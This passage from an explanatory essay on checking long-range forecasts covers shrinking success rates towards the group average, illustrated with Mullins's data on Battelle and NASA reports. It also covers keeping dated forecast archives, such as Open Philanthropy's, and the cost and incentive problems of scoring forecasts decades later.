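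Both methods need many comparable periods, which long-range forecasts rarely provide. Fifty years of data contain only two separate 25-year periods. The methods are more useful for forecasts of many countries whose errors are mostly independent, or for a model's yearly output, although yearly errors are often closely related.

### Shrinking the best score

A simpler correction, called shrinkage, moves each score towards the group average:

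adjusted score = group average + w × (own score − group average)

The weight w is the variance of true skill divided by the variance of skill and luck together. Careful forecasters use the same ratio to adjust an uncertain estimate. If scores differ only by luck, w is 0 and every model gets the group average. If luck plays no part, w is 1 and the scores stay as they are.

In Mullins's data, the most successful document was the Battelle Memorial Institute's *Agriculture 2000*, with seven successes in seven forecasts. NASA's *Outlook for Space* had 19 out of 28, or 68 percent. The success rates of the 16 documents vary more than luck alone would explain. A rough calculation from that variation gives w = n/(n + 12), where n is the number of forecasts checked in a document. This is equivalent to adding 12 forecasts with the average success rate of 35 percent to each document. Battelle's rate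 then falls from 100 to 59 percent, and NASA's from 68 to 58 percent.

Shrinkage gives too high a rate if the least successful documents are missing, because the group average is then too high. If the seven least successful documents had disappeared, the other nine would average 45 percent. With the same weight, Battelle's adjusted rate would be 65 percent instead of 59.

### Keeping records from the start

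Forecasters can avoid most of this work by saving each forecast in a dated archive that they can't change. Javier Prieto's *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) shows the form that Open Philanthropy's staff used. They entered a probability, a claim and a date, such as an 80 percent chance that a research institute will hire at least two postdocs by July 2022. They later scored each forecast as true, false or not assessed.

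Filling in such a form takes little time, and storing it is cheap. The bigger problem may be that a permanent record of mistakes could hurt forecasters' reputations, making them reluctant to take part. Tetlock promised his participants anonymity for this reason, but anonymous forecasters get no public credit for being right.

Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) reports that longer time horizons did not hurt the accuracy of forecasts at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. But the organisation became Open Philanthropy only in 2014, so few if any of the forecasts it had scored by 2022 can have been long-range.

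For computer models, the archive should also hold the code, data and settings. Others can then rerun an old model with the emissions or birth rates that actually occurred, and separate errors in the model from errors in its inputs. Hausfather and colleagues had to approximate this separation using the ratio of warming to forcing. Code takes more work to keep than a table of numbers, because old programs stop working on new computers unless someone maintains them.

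Someone also has to score the forecasts when they come due. The archive should list the data source to be used for scoring each forecast, and a backup in case that source disappears. If a question is hard to define precisely, forecasters can name judges in advance. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question about whether a disputed nuclear technology would prove effective before 2019. Two named people were to decide the answer, with three physicists to settle any disagreement. Naming an institution would be safer for a forecast 30 years ahead, because individual judges may die before it comes due.

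Scoring forecasts takes money long after the original project has ended. Different funders paid for Tetlock's questions in 1988 and for the analysis in 2022 and 2023. Tetlock and colleagues write that without Muehlhauser's prodding and support, their article "might never have been written".

Paying forecasters for accuracy is harder still. *Save 2050* (2026), which describes a system for collecting predictions about 2050, argues that a reward paid in that year would give almost no incentive today. This is too pessimistic for patient people, since someone who discounts future rewards by 5 percent a year would still value a payment 24 years away at 31 percent of its face value. The system could instead reward forecasters earlier, based on the market price of their predictions. But *Save 2050* acknowledges that such prices may reflect mostly noise and sentiment, because nothing ties them to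 the outcome until 2050.

In 1997, Tetlock's participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 50 and 100 years. The nuclear experts' average was 29 percent by 2047 and 40 percent by 2097, almost the same as the other forecasters'. Someone will have to keep those answers for another 71 years to score them all.
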